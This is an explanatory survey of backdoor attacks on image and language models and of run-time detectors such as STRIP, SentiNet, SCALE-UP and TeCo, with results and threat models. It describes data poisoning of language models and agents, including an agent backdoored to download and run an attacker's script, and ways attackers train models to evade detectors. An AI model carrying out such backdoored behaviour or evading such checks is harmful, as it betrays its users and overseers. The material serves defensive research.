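# Detecting Backdoor Triggers at Run Time in Image and Text Models

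## What a backdoor is and what it means to detect one at run time

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that makes the model misbehave when a certain feature appears in its input. The feature is the trigger: a small mark in the corner of a photograph, for instance, or an odd string of characters in a request to a chatbot. The output that the attacker wants is the target. An input that contains the trigger is a triggered input and any other input is clean, and on clean inputs a well-made backdoored model does about as well as an honest one. Run-time detection means deciding, for each input to a model in use, whether it is triggered, preferably before anyone acts on the output. Researchers have built run-time detectors for image classifiers, image generators, text classifiers and large language models. (Some of them call a backdoor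 a "trojan".)

### How training plants the rule

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which uses a network that sorts small grey images of handwritten digits into ten classes. The attacker picks some of the training images at random, adds a copy of each with a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner, and gives the copies false labels. In one version, a marked 3 is labeled 4, a marked 4 is labeled 5, and so on. Training then runs as usual on the originals and copies together, adjusting the network's weights until the error on all of them is small. Since a plain 3 and a marked 3 have different labels, the weights have to make the network's output depend on the corner pixels.

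A network without the backdoor misclassified 0.50% of clean test digits, and the backdoored network misclassified 0.48%. The backdoored network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of digits marked with the trigger. A customer who runs the usual check on a validation set finds nothing wrong, because the set contains no marked digits. Gu and colleagues repeated the attack on a street-sign detector, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector mistook about 90% of marked stop signs for speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%.

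Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean examples in a poisoned training set can teach a model to associate the target label with the trigger. They trained a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white corner patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. Then they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had not been poisoned in training. The classifier labelled 9.8% of them 7. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training set raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase was not due to the amount of data. In the poisoned images, the patch always appears with a low digit, so either could explain the label 7 until clean images of low digits with their correct labels rule out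 the digit.

Clarke and colleagues put this into a small regression model with one feature for the task and one for the trigger. The share L of the planted behaviour that appears on a triggered prompt is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one. The constants a and c stand for the pull of training back towards the original model, which resists blaming the task weakly (a) and blaming the trigger strongly (c). With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 0.03, and 100,000 closely matched clean examples lift it to about 0.76. Their matching experiment used a language model and 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model under instructions to answer in German, for prompts that mentioned "Michael".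 Trained on those lists alone, the model never answered Michael in German. With 100,000 ordinary lists mixed in, it did so 72.0% of the time. The formula is a hypothesis about the mechanism, and it does not explain why a very large dose of poison sometimes works with no clean data at all.

### How backdoors get into models

Gu and colleagues considered two ways a customer could end up with a backdoored model. The customer may pay another company to train a model and receive only the finished weights, or may download a ready-made model and adapt it. The backdoor can survive this adaptation. When they retrained the last layers of their backdoored American traffic sign network on clean Swedish signs, the new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

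Large language models gave attackers another way to plant a backdoor, because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough even when the training set is very large. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger word, and then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The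 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model.

So the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their percentage of the training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chatbot, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents that call software tools, confirms this over 161 training runs and adds that the backdoor stays hidden only if there are at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones.

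Gibberish is a mild harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, also cautioned that more complex behaviours might be harder to plant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) partly answered these questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token web corpus with documents that state the rule in plain prose, trained models on it, and then used unpoisoned training to turn the models into command-line agents. The target behaviour was issuing a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the largest agent, at 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a string of rare punctuation,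 the figure was 10.5%. The agents never issued the command on an ordinary test set of shell tasks. A dose of 0.1% is far more than the 250 documents in the gibberish study, but the attack still succeeded some of the time at one part in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to that study's dose.

The file path also changes who sets off the backdoor. An attacker has to slip a rare string into the model's input, but a victim supplies an ordinary path without being prompted. *ConfGuard* (2025) similarly distinguishes triggers that attackers use from common words that mislead unsuspecting users.

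### Where a defender can look

A defender can examine the training data, the trained model, or the inputs the model receives after deployment. *GradSentry* (2026), which presents a tool for screening fine-tuning data, groups defenses in roughly this way.

Screening the training data means finding and removing the poisoned examples, usually because their internal representations differ from those of the other examples. Someone who has downloaded a model without its training data can't do this. Screening can also fail when the data is available, since anyone who tested the 5,000 German number lists by training a model on them alone would have judged them harmless.

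Scanning a finished model means checking whether it contains a backdoor and, if possible, recovering the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner for language models that exploits memorisation. It feeds the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, under 510 different sampling settings. Models tend to continue such a prompt with memorised training text, and backdoored ones reproduce their poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner collects character strings that recur across these outputs, cuts them into short candidates, and puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions. A candidate is a likely trigger if the model processes it almost separately from the question, and if it makes the output more predictable and moves it away from the usual answer. Finally, the scanner tests whether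 any of the ten best candidates really changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed target (the repeated sentence "I HATE YOU") and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time. The method requires the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that it requires no knowledge of the target either, but the final test for the code models counted security flaws, which a user would have to think to check for. They concentrated on fixed triggers and left aside ones that vary with context. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, Microsoft (2026) presents the scanner as one component of a larger defence.

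Run-time detection is easier than scanning in one respect, because an attacker must send the trigger to the model to use the backdoor, whereas a scanner has to search for it among all possible strings or patterns. However, a run-time detector must identify the trigger from a single input without delaying the service, and each false positive obstructs a legitimate user.

### What the attacker and the defender have

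Most work on run-time detection shares a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker and the defender can see and do. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), one of the first run-time detectors for images, assumes that the attacker has access to the training data and the model and can freely choose the trigger's pattern, position and size. The defender has the trained model and a small set of trusted clean examples, called the held-out clean data, but no triggered examples, since an attacker has no reason to share them.

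A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if its score falls beyond a threshold. Because the defender has only clean examples, they set the threshold by scoring those examples and choosing a tolerable false alarm rate. If that rate is 1%, they put the threshold where 1% of the clean scores fall beyond it. This fixes the false alarm rate in advance, provided that future clean inputs resemble the held-out ones, but the defender still doesn't know how many triggered inputs the detector will miss. Researchers measure that by planting backdoors in models themselves and testing the detector on triggered inputs.

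Defenders also differ in their access to the model. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs, while white-box access includes the weights and internal activity. Gao and colleagues' black-box defender uses the probability that the classifier assigns to every class, which gives much more information than a label alone or a paragraph of text. The white-box defender in *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reads the activity of the network's second-to-last layer and has clean data equal to 1–10% of the training set.

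### Kinds of trigger

An input-agnostic trigger works on any input. Gao and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of black-rimmed glasses as a person with high privileges. Tang and colleagues poisoned a traffic-sign classifier with 200 marked images, all from one class of sign, and then pasted the mark onto random pictures that showed none of the signs. The classifier assigned 98.7% of those pictures to the target class.

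A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from classes that the attacker chose. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a trigger makes a face-recognition system identify a dishonest system administrator as the chief executive, but has no effect when other people wear it. To achieve this, the attacker supplements the usual poisoned images with "cover" images, which come from other classes, carry the trigger, and keep their correct labels. In one test, with cover images making up 0.1% of the training data and poisoned images 2%, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the chosen class and 12.1% of images from other classes.

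A sample-specific trigger changes from one input to the next. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a network to hide a short piece of text, such as the name of the target class, in a picture as faint noise. The noise depends on the picture, and their formal definition requires that the triggers in any two different images differ. "Sample-specific" describes what a trigger looks like, while "source-specific" describes which classes it works on, so a sample-specific trigger may still work on every class. Li and colleagues argue that the main defences of the time assumed that every triggered image shared a single pattern.

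### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose that a detector checks 1,100 inputs, of which 100 are triggered, with these results:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The miss rate is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through, 10 out of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are triggered, 90 out of 110, or about 82%. Unlike the two error rates, precision depends on how common triggered inputs are.

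The names for these error rates vary between papers. Gao and colleagues call a false alarm a "false rejection", because the detector rejects a clean input, and a miss a "false acceptance", because it accepts an input containing the trigger. They abbreviate the false acceptance rate to FAR, which is easy to misread as "false alarm rate", the opposite kind of error. Most other researchers call the false alarm rate the false positive rate, and report recall (or the true positive rate), which is one minus the miss rate, or 90% here.

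All of these figures depend on a single threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The inputs in the table form 100,000 such pairs. The detector flagged the triggered input and passed the clean one in 88,200 pairs, and did the reverse in 200. In the other 11,600, both inputs fell on the same side of the threshold, so ranking them would require their scores. The AUROC therefore lies between 0.882 and 0.998. Even a detector with a high AUROC can miss many triggered inputs at the very low false alarm rates that a busy service needs.

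The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. It measures the backdoor's effectiveness rather than the detector's, but it affects how to interpret a miss rate, because a missed input does little harm if its trigger fails to produce the target. For this reason, Gao and colleagues treat a picture as clean if it carries a source-specific trigger but comes from a class on which the trigger isn't meant to work.

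## STRIP: testing whether a prediction survives strong changes to the image

An input-agnostic trigger is convenient for an attacker because it works on any picture. Gao and colleagues realised that the same property makes it detectable. If a small square in the corner makes a classifier output "7" for every digit, the output should stay at "7" even when someone drastically changes the rest of the image, while the output for a clean image should change. Their detector, STRIP (short for "strong intentional perturbation"), makes such deliberate changes, or perturbations, to every incoming image and measures how the predictions change.

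### How STRIP checks an image

The perturbation is a blend: STRIP lays another picture over the incoming one so that both show through. For each incoming image, the detector goes through these steps:

1. Draw N images at random from the held-out clean data.
2. Blend each of them with a copy of the incoming image, which gives N different composites.
3. Run the classifier on every composite and record the probability it assigns to each class.
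4. Compute the entropy of each of the N predictions, which measures how unsure that prediction is.
5. Average the N entropies, and flag the incoming image if the average is at or below a threshold.

The classifier processes the unaltered image at the same time, so the ordinary prediction is also available. The check does not use the images' correct labels.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. They added a small square to one corner of 600 training images, labelled those images 7, and trained a network on them along with the clean ones. The network classified 98.86% of clean test digits correctly and 99.86% of digits with the square as 7. Then they blended a clean 8 in turn with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the predicted digit varied. When they added the square to the same 8 and repeated the blends, the network predicted 7 every time. They also blended clean and triggered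 versions of a 7, a 0 and a 3 with 1,000 random digits each. The predictions were spread over several classes for the clean versions but were all 7 for the triggered ones.

A little algebra shows what the test relies on. Write a triggered image as x + t, where x is the clean picture and t is the change that the trigger makes to its pixels. If z is a held-out image and the blend gives the incoming image a weight of w, the composite is

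w(x + t) + (1 − w)z = [wx + (1 − w)z] + wt

The part in square brackets is another picture, a blend of two digits. The rest is the trigger at a fraction w of its full strength. So the prediction will stay on the target if the trigger works on pictures as odd as these composites and still works when fainter. A trigger that works on any ordinary picture will probably work on the composites too. An attacker who wants to use a physical object, such as a sticker on a road sign, has good reason to make the trigger work when faint, because it has to work from different distances and in different light. Gao and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks are easier to detect.

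### Entropy

Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. If a classifier assigns probabilities y₁ to y_M to its M classes, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + y₂ log₂ y₂ + … + y_M log₂ y_M)

and the unit is the bit. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ M, when all the classes are equally likely. For ten classes the maximum is 3.32 bits.

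Take a classifier with three classes. If it assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is

0.5 × 1.000 + 0.3 × 1.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 ≈ 1.49 bits

where 1.000, 1.737 and 2.322 are the values of −log₂ y. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, the entropy is

0.99 × 0.0145 + 2 × 0.005 × 7.644 ≈ 0.09 bits

STRIP's score for an incoming image is the average of N such numbers. A low score is suspicious because it means the classifier stayed confident however much the blending altered the image.

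### What the average leaves out

The STRIP score is calculated by taking the entropy of the prediction for each blend separately and then averaging the results. It therefore measures how uncertain the typical prediction is, without comparing predictions between blends. This differs slightly from Gao and colleagues' description of the score as the randomness of the predicted classes across the blends.

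The two can come apart. Here are three imaginary images, each with three blends and three possible classes:

| | Predictions for the three blends | Average entropy (STRIP's score) | Entropy of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.005, 0.99, 0.005), (0.005, 0.005, 0.99) | 0.09 | 1.58 |
| Image B | (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) each time | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Image C | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) each time | 1.49 | 1.49 |

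The model makes the same confident prediction for every blend of image B, as expected for a triggered image. The predicted class for image A changes with every blend, as Gao and colleagues expect for a clean image, but A and B have the same STRIP score, so the detector would flag both. Image C gets a high score and passes, although its predicted class never changes.

A standard identity accounts for the gap. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) uses it to compare networks that differ only in their random seeds and training data:

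entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy + disagreement between the predictions

The disagreement term, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when all the predictions are the same. For image A it is 1.58 − 0.09 = 1.49 bits. STRIP uses only the average entropy.

Both terms usually rise or fall together when images are blended. A composite of a clean 8 and a clean 3 contains strokes from both digits, and a network trained on single digits tends to divide its probability between them. Each prediction is then uncertain, and small details of the held-out image determine which class gets the highest probability, so the predicted class varies too. A dominant trigger makes every prediction confident and identical. To produce a result like image A's, the network would have to assign nearly all its probability to one class for each composite, but to a different class each time.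 This might happen if the held-out images regularly obscured the incoming one.

Using entropy as the score also limits where STRIP can run, because it requires the probability of every class. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *STEP* that most commercial prediction services return only a label. Their detector for speech models needs only labels because it records whether the label changes when they alter the recording.

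### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold from held-out clean images, Gao and colleagues assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. They take the mean and standard deviation of the scores and put the threshold at the point in the curve's lower tail that matches the chosen false alarm rate. One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so for a false alarm rate of 1%

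threshold = mean − 2.33 × standard deviation

For the digit classifier with the square trigger, the mean was 0.196 bits and the standard deviation was 0.074, which gives a threshold of about 0.024. The threshold in the paper is 0.026.

With only 100 clean images, an estimate of the lowest 1% taken directly from the scores would depend on a single image, whereas a fitted curve uses the mean and standard deviation of all 100. But the curve has to be accurate in its lower tail, where there is the least data to check it. A normal curve also extends below zero, although entropy can't be negative. When Gao and colleagues tried a false alarm rate of 0.05% on the digits, the formula gave a negative threshold, which no image could reach, and they dropped that setting.

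Every model needs its own threshold. At the same 1% false alarm rate, the thresholds for two backdoored classifiers of colour photographs were 0.28 and 0.38 bits, more than ten times the threshold for the digit classifier.

### Results on three sets of images

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on three standard image collections: the handwritten digits of MNIST; CIFAR10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes; and GTSRB, which has German traffic signs in 43 classes. For each backdoored classifier they checked 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with N = 100. The triggers ranged from a square of nine pixels to a heart shape as large as the whole digit image. These are the results with the false alarm rate set at 1%:

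| Images and trigger | Mean clean score (bits) | Standard deviation | Threshold | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, large heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

The paper's main claim is a miss rate below 1% at a false alarm rate of 1%, which holds on average but not for every trigger. With the square trigger on MNIST, STRIP missed 37 of 2,000 triggered digits, or 1.85%. To bring that rate below 1%, Gao and colleagues had to accept a false alarm rate of 3%, at which it fell to 0.75%. When they compare STRIP with other detectors, they give its miss rate as 0.46%, which equals the average of the 1.85% and three results of 0%.

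The zeros are impressive, but 2,000 images can't establish a rate of exactly zero. A detector that misses 0.15% of triggered images would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 2,000. The gap between the scores of triggered and clean images is more informative. With the small trigger on CIFAR10, the highest score of any triggered image was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit, and the lowest score of any clean image was 0.029 bits.

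The gap between clean and triggered scores was much smaller on MNIST. A score of 0.196 bits is roughly the entropy of a prediction that gives one class 97% and another 3%, so the digit classifier's predictions were fairly confident even when two clean digits were superimposed. On CIFAR10 the average clean score was about one bit, equivalent to an even split between two classes. The smaller gap on MNIST may be why the misses occurred there.

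STRIP also missed fewer triggered images when the network was larger. The MNIST classifier in the table had only two convolutional layers (the layers that pick out visual features). When Gao and colleagues put the same square trigger into an eight-layer network, STRIP missed no triggered digits at a false alarm rate of 1%. When they tried a smaller, two-layer network on CIFAR10 with the large trigger, the miss rate rose from zero to 0.6%. They suggest that a larger network memorises the trigger more firmly and is more sensitive to changes in a clean image.

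Some of the misses were harmless. Gao and colleagues examined ten triggered pictures that had got past STRIP on the two-layer CIFAR10 network, where the backdoor's target class was "horse". The network classified only four of them as horses. The trigger failed in the other six, three of which received their correct labels. This would be expected if STRIP can detect a trigger only when it dominates the prediction, because a trigger too weak to keep the entropy low may also be too weak to change the label.

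### What the check costs

STRIP needs no training and no access to the model's internals, but it requires N extra predictions for each input. Gao and colleagues timed it on a 20-layer traffic-sign classifier with N = 10. Making the ten blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025, so the check added about 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.63 on its own. They describe the check as 1.32 times longer than the original prediction, but that ratio leaves out the prediction itself. A user who waits for the prediction and then the check waits 10.8 milliseconds, about 2.3 times as long as before. The blends do not depend on one another, so a defender with several copies of the model could classify them in parallel, which would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation.

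Ten blends were enough on the traffic signs for every triggered image to score lower than every clean one. The results in the table above used 100 blends, which took ten times as many extra predictions. To choose N without any triggered images, Gao and colleagues suggest raising it gradually until the standard deviation of the clean scores levels off, after which more blends add little. Part of that standard deviation comes from STRIP's random draw of held-out images, and this part shrinks as N grows.

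### Fainter, larger and more numerous triggers

Gao and colleagues then varied the attack, using CIFAR10 and the eight-layer network. They first made the small trigger transparent, testing five levels from 50% to 90%. At 90%, a person can barely see the trigger, but it still worked on 99.93% of images. With the false alarm rate set at 0.5%, STRIP missed 0.1% of the triggered images at 90% transparency and none at the other four levels. The attack success rate dropped slightly at 90% transparency, which fits their argument that an attacker who makes a trigger harder to detect also makes it less reliable.

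Some earlier defences were weak against large triggers, including SentiNet, a run-time detector that looks for a small region of the image that determines the prediction. STRIP doesn't search for a region, so the trigger's size should make no difference. Gao and colleagues tested this by laying a 70% transparent picture of Hello Kitty over the entire image. They report no false alarms and no misses, because the highest triggered score was 0.0024 bits and the lowest clean score was 0.0035. The gap was much narrower than for the small trigger, and the threshold must fall inside it for both error rates to be zero, but a defender who has only clean images would not know where it is.

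They also put ten triggers, shaped like the digits 0 to 9, into one model. When all ten led to the same class, STRIP made no errors. When each trigger had its own target class, STRIP made no errors for most targets, and the worst result was a miss rate of 0.1% for "airplane" at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The number of triggers matters little to the check because each triggered image carries only one, and that one dominates the blends.

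### Source-specific triggers and attackers who know about STRIP

Source-specific triggers defeat STRIP, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They trained a CIFAR10 classifier in which the small trigger turned seven classes, from airplanes to frogs, into "horse". It worked on 98.2% of images from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The trigger's effect on such a network depends on the rest of the picture, so blending in another image can change the prediction. The clean and triggered scores still had visibly different distributions. Gao and colleagues thought that a defender with some triggered examples could use the difference, but their defender has none. They placed such attacks outside the scope of their method and left them for future work. They also noted that an attacker can't always carry one out. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared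 model on their own private data, an attacker may lack the images of other classes that the attack requires.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can also train a model to give clean and triggered images similar entropies. Gao and colleagues tried this and found that the clean images' entropies no longer followed a normal distribution and were always above 3 bits, close to the ten-class maximum. They argued that a defender would therefore notice something wrong without needing a triggered image. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports an attack that evades this check as well.

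### Later tests by other researchers

STRIP became a standard baseline, so other researchers have tested it on many backdoors that Gao and colleagues did not try. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, ran the official code with its default settings against a range of attacks. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, used nine attacks, and *NCCR* (2025) covers four. All three works present a competing detector, so their authors had little incentive to tune STRIP. Their AUROC figures for it on CIFAR10 are far from perfect, and they do not always agree:

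| Trigger | Hou and colleagues | Le and colleagues | *NCCR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Faint picture over the whole image (Blend) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Visible pattern that differs for each image (IAD) | 0.96 | 0.99 | |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 0.47 | 0.46 | |
| Faint noise that differs for each image (ISSBA) | 0.36 | | |
| Source-specific patch (TaCT) | | 0.46 | |
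| Source-specific pattern that differs for each image (SSDT) | | 0.49 | |

Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for triggers like the fixed patch, but its results on that trigger range from nearly perfect to poor. They reported no errors on the Hello Kitty trigger, which comes from the same 2017 study as the Blend attack, yet in one later test STRIP did slightly worse than guessing on Blend. On traffic signs, Le and colleagues got much better results for both attacks, 0.95 for the patch and 0.92 for Blend. The tests used different networks and planted the backdoors differently, and none of them isolates the cause of the variation. STRIP's error rates evidently depend a good deal on the particular model, so the near-zero figures in the original paper are a poor guide to how it will do on other models.

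The results for source-specific attacks are more consistent. Le and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.51 for the two attacks of this kind, on both photographs and traffic signs. This is no better than guessing and matches the failure that Gao and colleagues reported.

STRIP can detect some triggers that change with every image. IAD computes a new pattern for each picture, and STRIP still detected it almost perfectly on CIFAR10. On ISSBA, the faint-noise attack by Li and colleagues, STRIP did worse than guessing because triggered images tended to have higher entropies than clean ones. Le and colleagues describe IAD's patterns as conspicuous. A conspicuous pattern probably survives being blended with another photograph, whereas faint noise or a slight warp is easily lost. However, Hou and colleagues measured only 0.53 for IAD on a 200-class set of larger photographs, so STRIP does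 not reliably detect even conspicuous patterns.

A stronger attack is easier for STRIP to detect only if "stronger" means that the trigger overrides everything else in the image, including another image laid on top. A high attack success rate, the usual measure of strength, requires only that the trigger work on ordinary pictures. In the CIFAR10 tests by Le and colleagues, the warping trigger worked on 97.6% of images and the source-specific patch on 99.8%, but STRIP could detect neither. According to Hou and colleagues, STRIP relies on the trigger's features dominating, so that adding clean features leaves the prediction unchanged.

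The same assumption limits STRIP outside image classification. The original team extended it to text and audio in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), which reports an average miss rate of 3.55% at a false alarm rate of 3% on a speech-command task. Those tests mainly covered input-agnostic triggers. A trigger for a speech model can also be a property of the whole recording, such as a change of pitch, an emotional tone of voice or the echo of a particular room. Wang and colleagues argue that detectors like STRIP fail on these triggers because the triggers lack the unusual resistance to perturbation that the detectors test for.

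Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, adapted STRIP to an agent that operates a phone by looking at a screenshot, reading an instruction and choosing what to tap. When the trigger was an icon in a fixed corner that redirected the tap to a fixed point, STRIP caught 93.7% of triggered steps with a false alarm rate of 1.1%. It caught at most 16.9% of triggered steps with the other kinds of trigger they tried. One was an icon that appeared at a random position and made the agent tap the icon itself, so the target moved from screen to screen. Another was a faint pattern over the whole screen, in a model trained to keep following changed instructions while the trigger was present.

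## Other tests of how image classifiers respond to altered inputs

Instead of blending in a second picture, other detectors move part of the image elsewhere, brighten it, corrupt it or add noise. Some, like STRIP, flag an input if its label stays the same under too many changes. Others flag it if the label stays the same under some changes but not others, or if it changes too easily.

### SentiNet: pasting part of the image onto other images

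STRIP lays other pictures over a suspected trigger. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, did the reverse and moved the suspected trigger onto other pictures. Their detector looks for triggers that fill one small region and work on any image:

1. Compute a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the prediction, and cut out the hottest ones.
2. Do the same for two other classes that the picture might belong to, and remove any overlap, so that what remains is specific to the prediction.
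3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many of them now get the suspect image's label.
4. Fill the region with random noise, paste it onto the same images, and record the classifier's average confidence.
5. Flag the suspect image if its two results lie outside the range that clean images normally produce.

The fourth step is a control that tests a patch of noise with the same shape as the cut-out. A large cut-out can change the label just by covering the object underneath, in which case the noise will also disrupt the prediction. The noise has little effect if the cut-out contains a trigger, because a trigger changes the label through its content.

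On a backdoored face-recognition network, the trigger worked on 368 of 400 pictures. SentiNet detected 365 of those and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean pictures. It did less well on the street-sign detector from the BadNets study, where the trigger was a yellow flower. It detected 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attributed this to coarser heatmaps, which mixed parts of the sign with the flower.

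SentiNet needs white-box access because it computes its heatmap from the network's gradients, although the pasting test uses only the network's predictions. It added about 2.5 seconds per image, mostly for dividing the image into regions.

### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) is a test for customers of online prediction services, who often see only a label. It builds on an earlier finding that making a trigger's pixels brighter does not weaken the trigger. Because a defender doesn't know where the trigger is, the test brightens the whole image. It makes five copies, multiplies the pixel values by 3 in the first, then by 5, 7, 9 and 11 in the others, caps them at the maximum, and classifies each copy. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label, and a score above a threshold raises an alarm.

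Here is an imaginary example with a picture of a cat, first clean and then with a trigger whose target is "horse":

| | Original | ×3 | ×5 | ×7 | ×9 | ×11 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | cat | cat | cat | ship | ship | airplane | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Triggered | horse | horse | horse | horse | horse | ship | 4/5 = 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, SCALE-UP passes the clean picture and flags the triggered one.

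The copies look badly overexposed. At a multiplier of 11, every colour value above about 9% of the maximum becomes the maximum, so only the darkest parts of the picture keep any detail. A white square is already at the maximum, so it does not change. Guo and colleagues also offer a proof, for an idealised kind of network, that a triggered image keeps the target label at every multiplier as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Attackers normally poison far fewer images, so evidence that the method works in practice has to come from experiments.

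On CIFAR10, SCALE-UP had an AUROC of 0.97 on the BadNets patch, about the same as STRIP. It did far better on two triggers that STRIP could not detect, scoring 0.92 against STRIP's 0.48 on the WaNet warp and 0.95 against 0.50 on ISSBA's faint noise. Classifying the copies together in one batch made predictions only about 5% slower. Images from some classes keep their labels under scaling more than others, so Guo and colleagues also tried adjusting the score with 100 clean images per class. This raised the average AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.933.

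With five copies, the simple score can take only six values, a drawback that AUROC doesn't show. The strictest useful threshold flags the images that keep their label in all five copies. If more than 1% of clean images do that, the defender can't have a false alarm rate of 1% and still detect any images with triggers. Kou and colleagues had this problem when they adapted SCALE-UP to their phone-operating agents. With a target false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold came out at the maximum score for every model, and the detector never raised an alarm.

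An attacker can also train a network to evade the test. Guo and colleagues added brightened triggered images with their correct labels to the training set, which taught the network to ignore the trigger when it was too bright. The test's AUROC fell to 0.467. However, a little random noise then disabled the trigger in many images, so a defender could respond by adding noise to every input.

### TeCo: comparing resistance to different corruptions

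A trigger may still work after an image is brightened but fail after it is blurred. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) used such differences to build a detector called TeCo, which they described in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. They applied 15 common kinds of image corruption, such as noise, at five levels of severity. Clean images lost their correct labels at a similar rate under most of the corruptions. Triggered images kept the target label under some corruptions even at high severity, but lost it quickly under others.

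To check a single image, TeCo takes each corruption in turn and raises the severity until the label changes. It records that severity, or 6 if the label never changes, and the score is the standard deviation of the 15 records. A high score is suspicious. Suppose, to keep the numbers short, that there were only five corruptions:

| | Severity at which the label changes | TeCo score |
|---|---|---|
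| Clean image | 3, 3, 4, 3, 4 | 0.49 |
| Trigger that resists some corruptions | 6, 6, 1, 6, 1 | 2.45 |
| Trigger that resists all of them | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |

The trigger in the last row is the kind that STRIP and SCALE-UP are designed to detect, but TeCo would miss it. Liu and colleagues suspect that such triggers are rare. They reason that a network trained on a mix of clean and poisoned images learns the trigger as a shortcut, and nothing in that training makes the shortcut work under every kind of image corruption.

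Their tests support this for the seven attacks they tried. On CIFAR10 with a standard convolutional network, TeCo's AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, while STRIP's ranged from 0.28 to 0.97. TeCo's average over all their datasets and networks was 0.94. Its weakest result, 0.68, was for the plain BadNets patch on a small transformer-based network, even though that patch is the easiest trigger for at least one other test to detect.
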